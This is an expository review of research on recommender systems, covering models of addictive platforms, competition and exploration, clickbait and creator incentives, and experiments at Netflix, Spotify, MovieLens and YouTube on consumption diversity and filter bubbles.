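Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model platforms that choose how addictive to be. Making a platform more addictive, for example with infinite scrolling or intrusive notifications, lowers the value of joining it but makes additional time there more tempting for those who have joined.

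The platforms first choose how addictive to be. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides limited attention among them. Each platform earns revenue in proportion to the attention it gets. The user looks ahead when joining but not while using the platforms, much like the split between the reflective and impulsive selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

In one of the paper's examples, spending attention a on a platform with addictiveness d gives a benefit of

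1 − e^(−(a − d)),

and each unit of attention costs the user 0.5 in other activities. A higher d lowers the benefit but raises the value of a little more attention, which is e^(−(a − d)).

Suppose the user has 0.5 units of attention. A single platform gets all of it even with addictiveness d = 0, so it has no reason to be addictive. Two platforms with d = 0 would get 0.25 each. If one raised d to 0.04, the user would shift attention until a little more of it was worth the same on either platform, giving 0.27 to the more addictive platform and 0.23 to the other. Each platform therefore keeps raising d until the user would be just as happy without it. They end up with 0.25 each again, but both services are worse than at d = 0.

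| User's attention | Addictiveness, one platform | User's payoff, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's payoff, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.072 |

The comparison reverses when the user has a full unit of attention. A single platform can now get more of the user's time by becoming more addictive, and it does so until joining is barely worthwhile for the user. With two platforms, the user can drop one and spend the time on the other, which limits how addictive both become. In this example, competition is better for the user once they have more than about 0.81 units of attention.

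The effect of competition depends on whether addictive features increase total screen time or only move it between apps. Adding platforms has much the same effect as making attention scarcer, because each platform then competes for a smaller share of it.

When addictiveness would not bring a single platform more attention, the platform could choose any level the user would accept. Ichihashi and Kim's result for scarce attention assumes that it chooses the lowest. They can drop this assumption if addictive features cost money to develop. If the cost is high enough, competition makes platforms more addictive however much attention users have, and the platforms would profit from agreeing on a cap on addictiveness. But if the features that hold people's attention also make the service more worth joining, competition always improves quality.

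### Usage limits and prices

A legal limit on use can make platforms less addictive by removing the reward for holding people longer. In the example, a user with 2 units of attention gets a payoff of zero with either one platform or two. With one platform, limiting use to 0.69 units leads the platform to set d = 0 and raises the user's payoff to 0.153.

An overall limit works less well with two platforms, because they still compete for shares of the permitted time. The best overall limit, about 0.54 units, gives the user only 0.113. A separate limit of 0.69 on each platform also removes the motive to compete for shares and gives the user 0.307.

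A limit that one person sets for themselves doesn't change how a platform designs its service, so in the model nobody sets one, even though everyone could gain if all did.

Charging users is another remedy. If platforms earn only a fixed subscription price, they gain nothing from extra attention and set d = 0. But they charge users for this improvement, and a single platform charges the full value of its service. Even with two platforms, users can be worse off than if the platforms were free. Suppose a user has one unit of attention and no other use for it. Two subscription platforms charge 0.155 each and leave the user with 0.477, whereas two free platforms choose d = 0.168 and leave the user with 0.565.

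The free platforms leave the user better off because a more addictive service makes additional time on it more valuable. A user who drops one platform therefore gains more from moving that time to the other, so each platform must offer the user more to be worth keeping. In this model, prices reliably make platforms less addictive but do not always benefit users. A service that charged a subscription and also sold advertising would still profit from holding users' attention.

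### Forward-looking recommenders with a rival

*How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) models platforms that learn what a user likes. Tastes are fixed, and users benefit whenever they like what they see, so there is no gap between engagement and user utility. A platform's recommendations depend only on its confidence that it has identified the user's favourite niche.

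Suppose a user likes a mainstream song 70% of the time, a song from their favourite niche 80% of the time and a song from the other niche 20% of the time. If the platform is 70% confident that the favourite is jazz, a jazz song has a 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% chance of success, so a myopic recommender plays mainstream music instead. It learns nothing from the response, because everyone likes mainstream music equally, so it never tries jazz again. A forward-looking recommender may play jazz to learn which niche the user prefers.

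The model measures impatience by a discount rate r and multiplies a payoff one unit of time later by e^(−r). The table uses a rate of 1 for the platform and 10 for the user. The last column starts from 88% confidence, and its middle row assumes a rival that offers only mainstream music.

| Recommender | Confidence needed to play the niche | Users who hear the niche in the long run |
|---|---|---|
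| Forward-looking, no rival | 64% | 66% |
| Forward-looking, with a rival | 78% | 45% |
| Myopic | 83% | 28% |

Without a rival, the platform experiments as much as its own patience justifies. A user who cares only about the present prefers the 70% chance to the 62% one, so the myopic recommender is better for them. But if the user is as patient as the platform, the amount of experimentation is exactly right for them.

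A platform with a rival has to take the user's patience into account. If the platform plays jazz too early, an impatient user switches to the rival's mainstream song, and the platform gets neither revenue nor data. Cao and colleagues prove that both platforms then experiment as much as the user would want, even if both are far more patient than the user. Replacing two myopic recommenders with forward-looking ones therefore benefits users.

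This result relies on the generous assumptions that users can see both recommendations before choosing, can switch at no cost, and know as much as the platform about how likely they are to enjoy the next item. If content could tempt users without benefiting them, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model, catering to their impatience could do harm.

Competition can also lead platforms to spend more on the better recommender than it earns them. Cao and colleagues simulated the payoffs because they could not calculate them exactly. The table uses their results for a user with a discount rate of 10, with the cost of upgrading set to 1.

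| A platform's payoff | If its rival upgrades | If its rival stays myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 2.45 | 3.80 |
| Stays myopic | 1.75 | 2.99 |

Each platform earns more by upgrading, whatever its rival does, so both upgrade and earn 2.45 instead of the 2.99 they would earn if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave both players worse off. Part of the gain from upgrading alone comes from taking the rival's users, and that part disappears when both upgrade. At this level of user patience, the dilemma arises for upgrade costs between about 0.45 and 1.70. If users are so impatient that their discount rate is 300 or more, neither platform finds an upgrade costing 1 worthwhile, and the dilemma does not arise. Users benefit from the dilemma because they get better recommendations when both platforms upgrade.

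### Users who visit once and users who can't switch

*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about competition. In its model, two platforms each commit to a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options is best by trying them. Users arrive one at a time, choose a platform and never return. If every user picks the platform with the better expected result, both platforms adopt a greedy algorithm, which never experiments on purpose. Experimenting worsens the service for the current user, who won't benefit later and so goes to the rival, which also gets the data.

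Weaker competition can improve the service. If some users choose a platform at random, the platform can learn from them and later attract other users with better recommendations. In simulations, giving one platform a head start has a similar effect on it. Without any competition, though, a platform has little reason to improve. Aridor and colleagues therefore describe an inverted U, in which algorithms are best at intermediate levels of competition.

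The two models differ mainly in who benefits from the experiments. In Cao and colleagues' model, the same user returns and gets better recommendations, so a patient user tolerates some experimentation. As that user becomes less patient, the platforms approach the greedy policy, as in *Competing Bandits*. The greedy policy is best for a single, completely impatient user, but with a stream of different users it deprives later arrivals of what the platform could have learnt from earlier ones.

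Even patient users can end up on a worse platform if they depend on each other's data. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2023) models users who may care about the future but must choose one platform and stay with it. Suppose a worse algorithm that has everyone's data is worth 70 to each user, while a better one would be worth 80 if everyone used it but only 60 to someone using it alone. Nobody wants to move alone, so everyone can remain with the worse platform.

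In the model, what users get in equilibrium can be anywhere from what the best algorithm would give a lone user to the best that everyone could achieve together. Making platforms share their data doesn't fully solve the problem, because each user would prefer a platform that experiments less and learns from other people's experiments, so there can be too little experimentation overall.

### Comparing platforms that exaggerate

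A software assistant could save users from committing to one platform by requesting recommendations from several and picking the best. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) call this assistant a user agent and examine when it leaves people better off than staying on their original platform. Platforms can exaggerate how relevant their items are. If the agent accepts their claims as accurate, it is a Nash equilibrium for every platform to make the strongest possible claim, and the agent can then do no better than choose at random.

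The agent can learn how much each platform exaggerates, but only from items that the user actually consumes. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average benefit per recommendation is at least

G − nL/T − v/(2k).

G is the gain from comparing the platforms' items at their true values, n is the number of platforms, and T is the number of recommendations so far. L is the loss from learning to judge one platform, v is how much a platform's exaggeration varies, and k is how random the agent's choices are. A platform that always exaggerates by the same amount has v = 0 and does no lasting harm, because the agent learns to correct for the exaggeration.

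With the settings used in most of the experiments, L is about 13.4, on a scale where a perfect item is worth 1. If G is 0.1 and exaggeration is steady, the formula guarantees a benefit after about 670 recommendations with five platforms, or 1,340 with ten. These are upper limits, so users may benefit sooner. They can also be much worse off at first. In one constructed market with 20 platforms, the original platform gives 0.5 per item, one rival gives 1 and the other 18 give nothing. Over the first ten recommendations, a user of the agent averages at most 0.15 per item.

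In simulations with 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, the average user was worse off after 64 rounds. After 4,096 rounds, the average user was better off by 0.048, but about a third of users were still worse off. In a second simulation, which used Amazon product data, the average user did slightly worse than on the original platform, though the difference could have been due to chance. Access to more platforms therefore helps when they offer something much better and the user consumes enough for the agent to learn which claims to trust.

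### Clickbait and quality

Creators also respond to what platforms reward. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, which users like, or into tricks such as sensational titles, which users dislike. Both increase engagement, and the platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would still accept.

Suppose an item with quality q and clickbait tricks k is worth 1 + q − k to the user and generates engagement of q + k. Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator, each unit of quality costs 1, and tricks are free. A creator who adds no quality can use one unit of tricks before the user refuses the item, for engagement of 1. A creator who adds 0.5 units of quality can use 1.5 units of tricks, for engagement of 2. Quality and tricks rise together because users tolerate more tricks in better content.

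When the platform ranks by engagement and all users tolerate tricks equally, every creator uses as many tricks as users will accept, so the user's utility is always zero. If the platform instead chose at random among acceptable items, creators would have no reason to put effort into tricks or quality, and the user's utility would be 1. When users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, engagement-based ranking can give them more or less utility than random choice.

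Immorlica and colleagues also prove that, when all users are alike, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what people consume, because creators have to put more of their effort into tricks. The researchers suggest that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make tricks easier.

But users can be worse off when quality is higher. With two creators in the example, raising the cost of a unit of tricks from 0 to 0.5 cuts average quality from 0.67 to 0.14 but raises the user's average utility from 0 to 0.08. Some creators now use fewer tricks than users would accept. A platform that published its formula to raise quality could therefore leave its users worse off.

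Immorlica and colleagues tested whether quality and tricks go together, using tweet ratings that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 people. They treated likes as a sign of quality and anger as a sign of tricks. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The test is weak because anger might itself attract likes.

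### When effort pays off too slowly

Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, model creators who make something new in every period. As Stackelberg leader, the platform first commits to its learning algorithm. The creators then choose their effort in a Nash equilibrium. In each period, the platform chooses a creator before it sees the new item, based on the quality of the creator's past work.

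Standard algorithms for this task gradually reduce how much each new observation affects their recommendations, for example in proportion to 1/√t after t periods. This works well when a creator's past record is independent of the algorithm, but here it gives creators less and less reason to make an effort.

Suppose making an item of quality p costs p², and a creator's discount factor is 0.9. One more unit of quality raises the creator's chance of being chosen in each later period by at most the learning rate. The later periods have a total weight of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the learning rate is 0.01, quality p brings at most 0.09p in future benefit, which exceeds the cost only if p is below 0.09. After 100 times as many periods have passed, the learning rate falls to 0.001 and the limit on quality falls to 0.009. More patient creators put in more effort, but it also tends to zero as the learning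 rate falls.

The proposed fix is to permanently stop recommending a creator after any item below a fixed standard. With ten creators, each expects a tenth of the recommendations, and the highest standard they will meet is √(0.9/10) = 0.3. They then produce quality of about 0.3 in every period except the last, when no future recommendations are at stake. With 100 creators, quality falls to about 0.09 because each has fewer future recommendations to lose. A second version gives creators different standards and can reserve part of the audience for each. A creator with the whole audience to themselves would accept a standard of about 0.95.

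These results require the platform to measure quality exactly and to see every item, including those it didn't recommend. If ratings were noisy, one unlucky score could end a creator's career. The model also assumes that creators plan all their items at the start, so it doesn't show how they would react to surprises. The more robust lesson is that a platform needs to respond quickly to changes in quality if it wants creators to invest in quality.

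### Losing the niche providers

Some creators respond to poor engagement by leaving. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, give a small example with six users and three providers, who might make pop, jazz and folk. Each provider needs two users in every period to stay. In the table, the example's free parameter is 0.1.

| User | Myopic matching, first period | Myopic matching, later | Planned matching |
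|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Pop, 2 each | Pop, 2 each | Pop, 2 each |
| 3 | Pop, 1.1 | Pop, 1.1 | Jazz, 0.9 |
| 4 | Jazz, 2 | Jazz, 2 | Jazz, 2 |
| 5 | Jazz, 1.1 | Jazz, 1.1 | Folk, 0.9 |
| 6 | Folk, 2 | Jazz, 0 | Folk, 2 |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

Myopic matching gives every user their favourite provider at first. The folk provider gets only one user and leaves, so user 6 gets nothing of value from then on. Planned matching sends user 5 to the folk provider and, because this would leave the jazz provider with too few users, sends user 3 to jazz. Users 3 and 5 each lose 0.2 per period, while user 6 gains 2 per period once the folk provider would otherwise have left. Planned matching is better if the planner's discount factor is above 0.2.

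The planner considers only users' welfare, and keeps the niche provider because it is useful to them. Keeping it can leave one user much worse off. In the paper's second example, with the same parameter, a plan that raises total utility by only 0.1 gives one user 0.8 less utility than their favourite provider would.

On average, creators appear to post only slightly more when they get more attention. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of professional creators to more of their followers. These creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but posted only 0.19% more. One group was more responsive, posting about 1.5% more, though that estimate is imprecise. Facebook built a model to identify the more responsive creators and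 used it in its ranking. The experiment didn't measure the quality of posts, and a small average effect doesn't rule out a few creators leaving permanently.

### Where patience and the equilibrium concept matter

The effect of forward-looking recommenders depends mostly on how patient users are. If users are about as patient as the platform, its experiments suit them even without a rival. Monopoly harms them only when they are much less patient. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, when users look ahead matters more than how patient they are. The model would no longer apply if users also looked ahead while using an app, because they could join it and still resist its pull. The loss of niche providers doesn't depend on users' foresight, because users in that example accept what the platform recommends.

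Some results would change if players could react to each other's past behaviour. Suppose two platforms each earn 5 a month if both avoid an addictive feature and 4 if both use it, while a platform that uses it alone earns 7. If each threatens to use the feature forever once the other does, both will avoid it as long as their monthly discount factor is at least 2/3. In a Markov perfect equilibrium where the state doesn't record past behaviour, they can't make this threat, so both use the feature. Cao and colleagues likewise consider only strategies that depend on a platform's current belief about the user.

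The remedy for weak creator effort depends on whether the platform can commit to dropping creators who miss the standard. If it drops the only creator who serves some group of users, it will be tempted to take that creator back. Creators who expect this have less reason to meet the standard.

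## Evidence on the range of what people consume

In theory, a recommender can trap users in one type of content, keep their viewing varied or drive niche providers out of business. Several large experiments have measured how recommenders affect the range of what people consume. Their results seem to conflict, partly because researchers use "diversity" to mean the variety within one person's consumption, the differences between people's consumption, or how evenly total consumption is spread across popular and less popular items.

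### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose three people watch the same number of videos, and every video is comedy, cricket or cookery.

| What they watch | Types per person | Chance that two people's videos match | Concentration of total viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches half comedy, half cricket | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone watches a third of each | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One watches only comedy, one only cricket, one only cookery | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

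The third column gives the chance that a random video watched by one person is of the same type as a random video watched by another. The last column is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of total viewing. It runs from near 0, when viewing is spread thinly, to 1, when everyone watches the same thing.

If a platform moves these people from the first row to the third, each person's viewing narrows, but people become less alike and total viewing less concentrated. Moving them from the second row to the third narrows each person's viewing even more, but doesn't change the concentration of total viewing.

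When n people watch equal amounts, the measures are linked by

HHI = (1/n) × (average HHI within a person) + (1 − 1/n) × (average chance that two people's videos match).

In the third row, this is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. With millions of users, the first term is close to zero. The HHI of a large platform therefore measures how much people's consumption overlaps, and barely measures how varied each person's consumption is.

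### A frozen recommender against an updated one

The largest of these experiments, reported by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, followed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other had the version that most subscribers use, to which engineers made twelve major changes during the experiment. These included separate ranking models for some rows of the homepage and new weights on the outcomes the system predicts. The design of the homepage stayed the same.

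| Outcome | Effect of the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |

The researchers also sorted titles by popularity into hits (the top 5%), middling titles (the next 45%) and niche titles (the bottom half). Hits lost share in both recommendations and plays. Most of the lost share went to middling titles, and the niche titles' share barely changed.

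Aridor and colleagues explain this by how much data each title generates. A recommender that can't predict whether someone would like a less popular title tends to recommend a hit instead. Suppose the best title for 50% of users is a hit, for 40% a middling title and for 10% a niche one. The recommender identifies half of the users best suited to a middling title and a tenth of those best suited to a niche one, and shows everyone else a hit. Hits then get 79% of recommendations, middling titles 20% and niche titles 1%. If an update raises the two identification rates by a fifth, to 60% and 12%, the shares become 74.8%, 24% and 1.2%. Middling titles gain most because they generate enough data for the recommender to learn from and have enough potential viewers for better predictions to change many recommendations.

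There is mild evidence that people liked what they found. Subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, but both measures fell slightly as a share of all plays. The researchers suggest that the extra plays were of titles people liked a little less but would not otherwise have tried.

All six authors worked at Netflix during the project. The sample is huge and the assignment was random, so the figures are probably sound. However, the rise in engagement was nearly guaranteed, because Netflix had tested each change separately and kept those that did well. The shift away from hits is more informative, because it is evidence against the fear that better prediction of engagement must push everyone towards the same few titles.

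The experiment provides less evidence about variety within each person's viewing. The number of different titles rose about twice as fast as the number of plays, so people sampled more widely by that measure. But the number of titles also rises when someone goes from three crime dramas to four, so it can't rule out Knight's worry that a platform could keep people satisfied by rotating more of what they already know.

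### Replacing the recommender with a simpler one

Two months of updates change a recommender only slightly. To estimate the effect of larger changes, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* fits a statistical model to the viewing of about two million US Netflix subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal to a user depends on the user's past viewing, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends the title. The researchers then use the model to estimate what people would watch if they were given different recommendations. The table gives changes relative to the current recommender.

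| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Engagement here is the probability that a user watches anything on a given day. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally viewing is spread across titles, and is zero when all titles get equal viewing.

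A list of the most popular titles would raise the HHI as much as cutting the number of equally popular titles by 30% would. The Gini coefficient would hardly change, which the researchers attribute to a small group of hits that dominate viewing about equally. A study that reported only the Gini coefficient could therefore miss most of the change.

Random recommendations would reduce the HHI by only 2.5% and engagement by 16%. The current recommender therefore seems to reduce diversity across the whole audience only slightly, but these figures don't measure how varied each person's viewing is.

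The model also separates the effect of recommendations from what people would have watched anyway. Users who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than the average user who isn't. About 51% of that gap exists because the recommender selects users who were already more likely to watch. Another 7% is the boost a recommendation would give with any user, and the remaining 42% arises because the selected users respond more strongly than average. This last effect is largest for moderately popular titles, which fits the result of the 60-day experiment.

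These are simulations, but the researchers checked the model against a real experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed some groups of subscribers more titles of a particular kind, such as films instead of series. The model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they actually switched to. The comparison with matrix factorisation is less reliable, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version, which may exaggerate the current system's advantage. On the other hand, they note that people would probably trust a worse recommender less. The model ignores this effect, which would make the losses larger. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

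### Narrower listeners on Spotify

An earlier experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen offered each of them ten podcasts to try. One group saw podcasts that a neural network picked using their music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Both lists were meant only to increase podcast listening.

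Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%, and the share of users who streamed any podcast rose from 4.8% to 6.5%. Among those who listened, the variety of podcasts they streamed fell by 11.51%.

The measure of variety was Shannon entropy. If a listener's streams fall into categories with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, entropy is

−(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …).

It is 0 for someone who listens to only one category and ln 2, or 0.69, for someone who splits their listening equally between two. The average fell from 0.62 to 0.55, equivalent to a drop from about 1.9 equally used categories to 1.7.

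Listeners also became less alike in what they played. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix rose by 5.96%. Holtz and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between engagement and diversity.

The engagement result is strong, but the evidence for narrowing is weaker than the percentage suggests. Personalisation led more people to listen, so the two groups of listeners differed in more than the recommendations they received. The researchers corrected for this by estimating the effect on people who would have listened with or without personalisation, and found a similar drop of 11.29%.

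A harder problem is that the average listener streamed only about 1.6 podcasts with the popular list and 1.5 with the personalised one, so the measure depends heavily on how many category labels each podcast carries. Spotify's data split each stream equally between the podcast's labels, so one podcast labelled both comedy and education scores the same as one comedy podcast and one educational podcast. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop comes from podcasts with fewer labels. The experiment also covers only people's first podcasts, not the rest of what they listened to.

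Even at face value, the Spotify result is compatible with the one from Netflix. Spotify's listeners moved roughly as in the three-person example, from a shared mix towards separate specialities. That should make total listening less concentrated, and the Gini coefficient among the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts did fall, from 0.692 to 0.642. Both companies therefore found that better personalisation spread consumption beyond the hits. Only Spotify measured the variety of categories each person consumed, so Netflix subscribers may or may not have narrowed in the same way.

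The comparisons differ too. Spotify replaced a list of popular podcasts with a personalised one, while Netflix replaced a personalised selection with a slightly better one. Most of any narrowing might happen when personalisation is first introduced.

Some recommenders have the opposite effect. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or higher but made total sales more concentrated. To illustrate, they imagine four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender persuades all four to consume A and B instead, each user's variety doubles, but total consumption becomes more concentrated, with the HHI rising from 0.25 to 0.5. A recommender's effect on diversity therefore depends on whether it directs people to the same items or to different ones, and on what it replaces.

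### What people expect to like

People can also narrow their consumption without a recommender. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers an explanation based on what people expect to enjoy. Its simulated users have fixed tastes but learn how much they like an item only by trying it. Users tend to like similar items about equally, so trying one also changes what they expect from others like it.

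In a small example, four films lie on a circle, and the user initially expects a value of 0 from each. The values of neighbouring films have a correlation of 0.5, and those of opposite films 0.25. The user tries one film and gets a value of 0.5. They now expect 0.25 from each of its neighbours and 0.125 from the film opposite, so they choose a neighbour.

If the first film is a disappointment, worth −0.5, they expect −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the film opposite. A user who cares only about expected enjoyment jumps to the far side of the circle. But the user is also less uncertain about the neighbours, with a variance of 0.75 against 0.94 for the opposite film. If users judge a film by

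expected value − ½ × (dislike of risk) × variance,

anyone whose dislike of risk is above 4/3 chooses a neighbour of the film they disliked. At a value of 2, for instance, a neighbour scores −1.00 and the opposite film −1.06. A cautious viewer can therefore keep watching mediocre thrillers because at least they know what to expect.

In the full simulation, users choose 20 of 200 items. Without recommendations, their successive choices get closer and closer together. The recommender has information on how much people in general value each item and combines this with the user's own beliefs. With recommendations, users explore more widely and enjoy what they consume more, but they also become more alike.

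The increase in similarity does not contradict the Spotify result. The simulated recommender has no information about individual tastes beyond what users believe, so it steers everyone towards items that are good for people in general. The simulation also compares its recommender with no recommendations, whereas Spotify's comparison group already had a list of hits.

Among users who have no recommender and don't mind risk, those with the most varied consumption tend to be worse off, because they keep moving on after disappointments. A platform that took variety as a sign of satisfaction would rank them as the most satisfied.

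The simulation assumes that recommendations work by changing beliefs. An experiment tested this on MovieLens, the non-commercial film site that supplied the ratings data for several earlier studies. Under the plan in *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the site would take the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings for each participant and divide them at random into three sets of similar quality.

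- It would neither recommend films in the first set nor ask about them.
- It would ask participants how much they expected to like films in the second set, and how sure they were, but never recommend them.
- It would ask the same questions about films in the third set and also recommend them, with a predicted rating.

The difference in viewing between the first two sets measures the effect of merely drawing attention to a film. The difference between the second and third measures the added effect of recommending it.

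*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations also changed which films people expected to enjoy, and that those expectations helped explain what they watched. It found that information about how well a film would suit the participant mattered more than drawing attention to it, particularly for less experienced viewers. An earlier version, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), reports that recommendations reduced uncertainty about the films people were least sure of.

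Someone who starts watching Korean thrillers after a recommendation may therefore have discovered an existing taste rather than acquired a new one. The plan limited the experiment to people who had rated more than 100 films, so the size of the effect could differ for casual viewers.

*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes data on such expectations available to other researchers. One suggested use is to measure how unexpected a good recommendation was to the user. This could help distinguish recommenders that introduce people to things from those that predict what they would have found anyway.

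### Short experiments and slow tastes

The Netflix experiment lasted 60 days and the Spotify experiment 14. If familiarity builds at 1% a week, as in the earlier music example, a change in recommendations would have produced about 8% of its eventual effect on familiarity after 60 days and 2% after 14. Experiments this short mostly measure how people with their existing tastes respond to different recommendations.

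A trend within the experiment can hint at slower changes. At Netflix, the weekly effects on engagement held steady or grew. Any growth could have come from users' developing tastes, but it could also have come from engineers adding some of the tested changes near the end.

Holtz and colleagues followed Spotify's users for another eleven weeks after the experiment ended and found that the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and in some cases disappeared. They conclude that a company can correct the problem if its recommendations affect listening in undesirable ways.

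That conclusion is reasonable for a two-week exposure, but most listeners had streamed only one or two podcasts, so a habit stock had little time to build. The later weeks are also hard to interpret because Spotify removed the row of suggested podcasts after the experiment, then gave everyone the personalised version in late May. From then on, the two groups would have become more alike even if the first two weeks had produced a lasting effect.

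During the experiment, personalisation also led to 10.47% more podcast streams from parts of the app that it did not directly change, and made those streams slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the home screen and later returned to it through search or their library.

Variety may matter more in the long run than these experiments can detect. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Spotify by Anderson and others, in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety makes people stay, a recommender that reduces it could gain streams now and lose subscribers later. But the study was observational, and people who enjoy many kinds of music may get more out of a subscription.

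None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a forward-looking policy instead of a myopic one. Both versions of the Netflix recommender optimised proxies for retention, and the twelve changes between them altered many things at once. The two Spotify lists differed in how personalised they were, and neither changed in response to what users did. The MovieLens experiment varied which films people saw but not the recommender's planning horizon.

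The results therefore don't test whether a more patient platform will build new tastes or shift users towards the tastes that are easiest to satisfy. But they measure how recommendations change what people are exposed to, which is a starting point for such predictions. The shift away from hits at Netflix should grow over the years if familiarity makes moderately popular titles more appealing, but should end when the recommendations stop if tastes return to a baseline.

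Netflix regularly keeps a small share of its subscribers on an older recommender, so it could run the test described earlier, with two versions that differ only in how far ahead they optimise. To detect slow changes in taste, it would have to keep both horizons fixed for years, apply every other update to both versions, and record the mix of genres each person watches.

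## Evidence on rabbit holes and political filter bubbles

The Netflix and Spotify experiments measured the variety of people's entertainment. Critics of recommenders worry more about politics and mental health. They fear that feeds create filter bubbles by surrounding people with like-minded posts, or draw people step by step into narrower and sometimes more extreme material. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) calls the second process a "rabbit hole".

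Rabbit holes and filter bubbles are both supposed effects of recommenders on what people see and watch. If someone's viewing becomes more extreme, the recommender is responsible only if their existing tastes, searches or links from friends would not have led them to the same content. Whether that content changes their opinions is a separate question. Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence arises because some studies measured feeds and others measured opinions.

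### Why viewing logs can't settle it

Suppose Dan watches one video about immigration in January, and by December half of his viewing is about it. The recommender may have kept offering him such videos until he came to like them. Or a local dispute may have made him care about the subject, and the recommender only made the videos easier to find. In both cases, recommendations and viewing rise together in the logs.

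The share of views that come from recommendations doesn't measure how much a recommender changes what people watch, because a good recommender suggests videos they were about to look for. Checking whether recommendations or clicks came first doesn't help either, because each recommendation responds to earlier clicks and influences later ones.

### Bots with borrowed histories

Researchers can break the loop between viewing and recommendations by controlling the viewing history. They open an account, have a program watch chosen videos, and record what the platform recommends. In one audit of YouTube, bots watched videos promoting misinformation and then videos debunking it, to test whether the debunking videos would reduce misinformation in the recommendations. They did, to a degree that varied by topic, but for some topics no filter bubble had formed in the first place.

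*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common objection to automated audits. Recommenders reflect preferences learned from users, so an audit that doesn't control for user behaviour can't show that the algorithm itself amplifies anything. For example, a bot that always clicks the angriest headline will probably end up with an angry feed, but few people may behave like that.

Counterfactual bots address part of the objection by starting from real people's viewing histories. In a 2024 study of YouTube, four bots first watched the same videos as a real user. One continued with whatever that user went on to watch. The other three each followed a different rule: take the top recommendation beside the current video, a random one from the same list, or a random video from the homepage. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations had less partisan viewing than the real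 users, and the difference was greatest for heavy consumers of partisan videos.

The study also measured how long a partisan viewing history affects YouTube's recommendations. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more gradually.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube steadily pulls typical viewers towards the extremes. But bots have no tastes that could change, so the method shows whether the recommender is more partisan than the user's present tastes, not where those tastes came from. If years of recommendations had built up someone's habit stock for partisan videos, that person would now choose such videos more often than YouTube offered them, and the method would attribute the whole difference to the user.

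### Slanted recommendations for real people

Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations, then altered the recommendations to give some participants an ideologically balanced choice and others a slanted one. Participants chose what to watch and then answered questions about their political views. They watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

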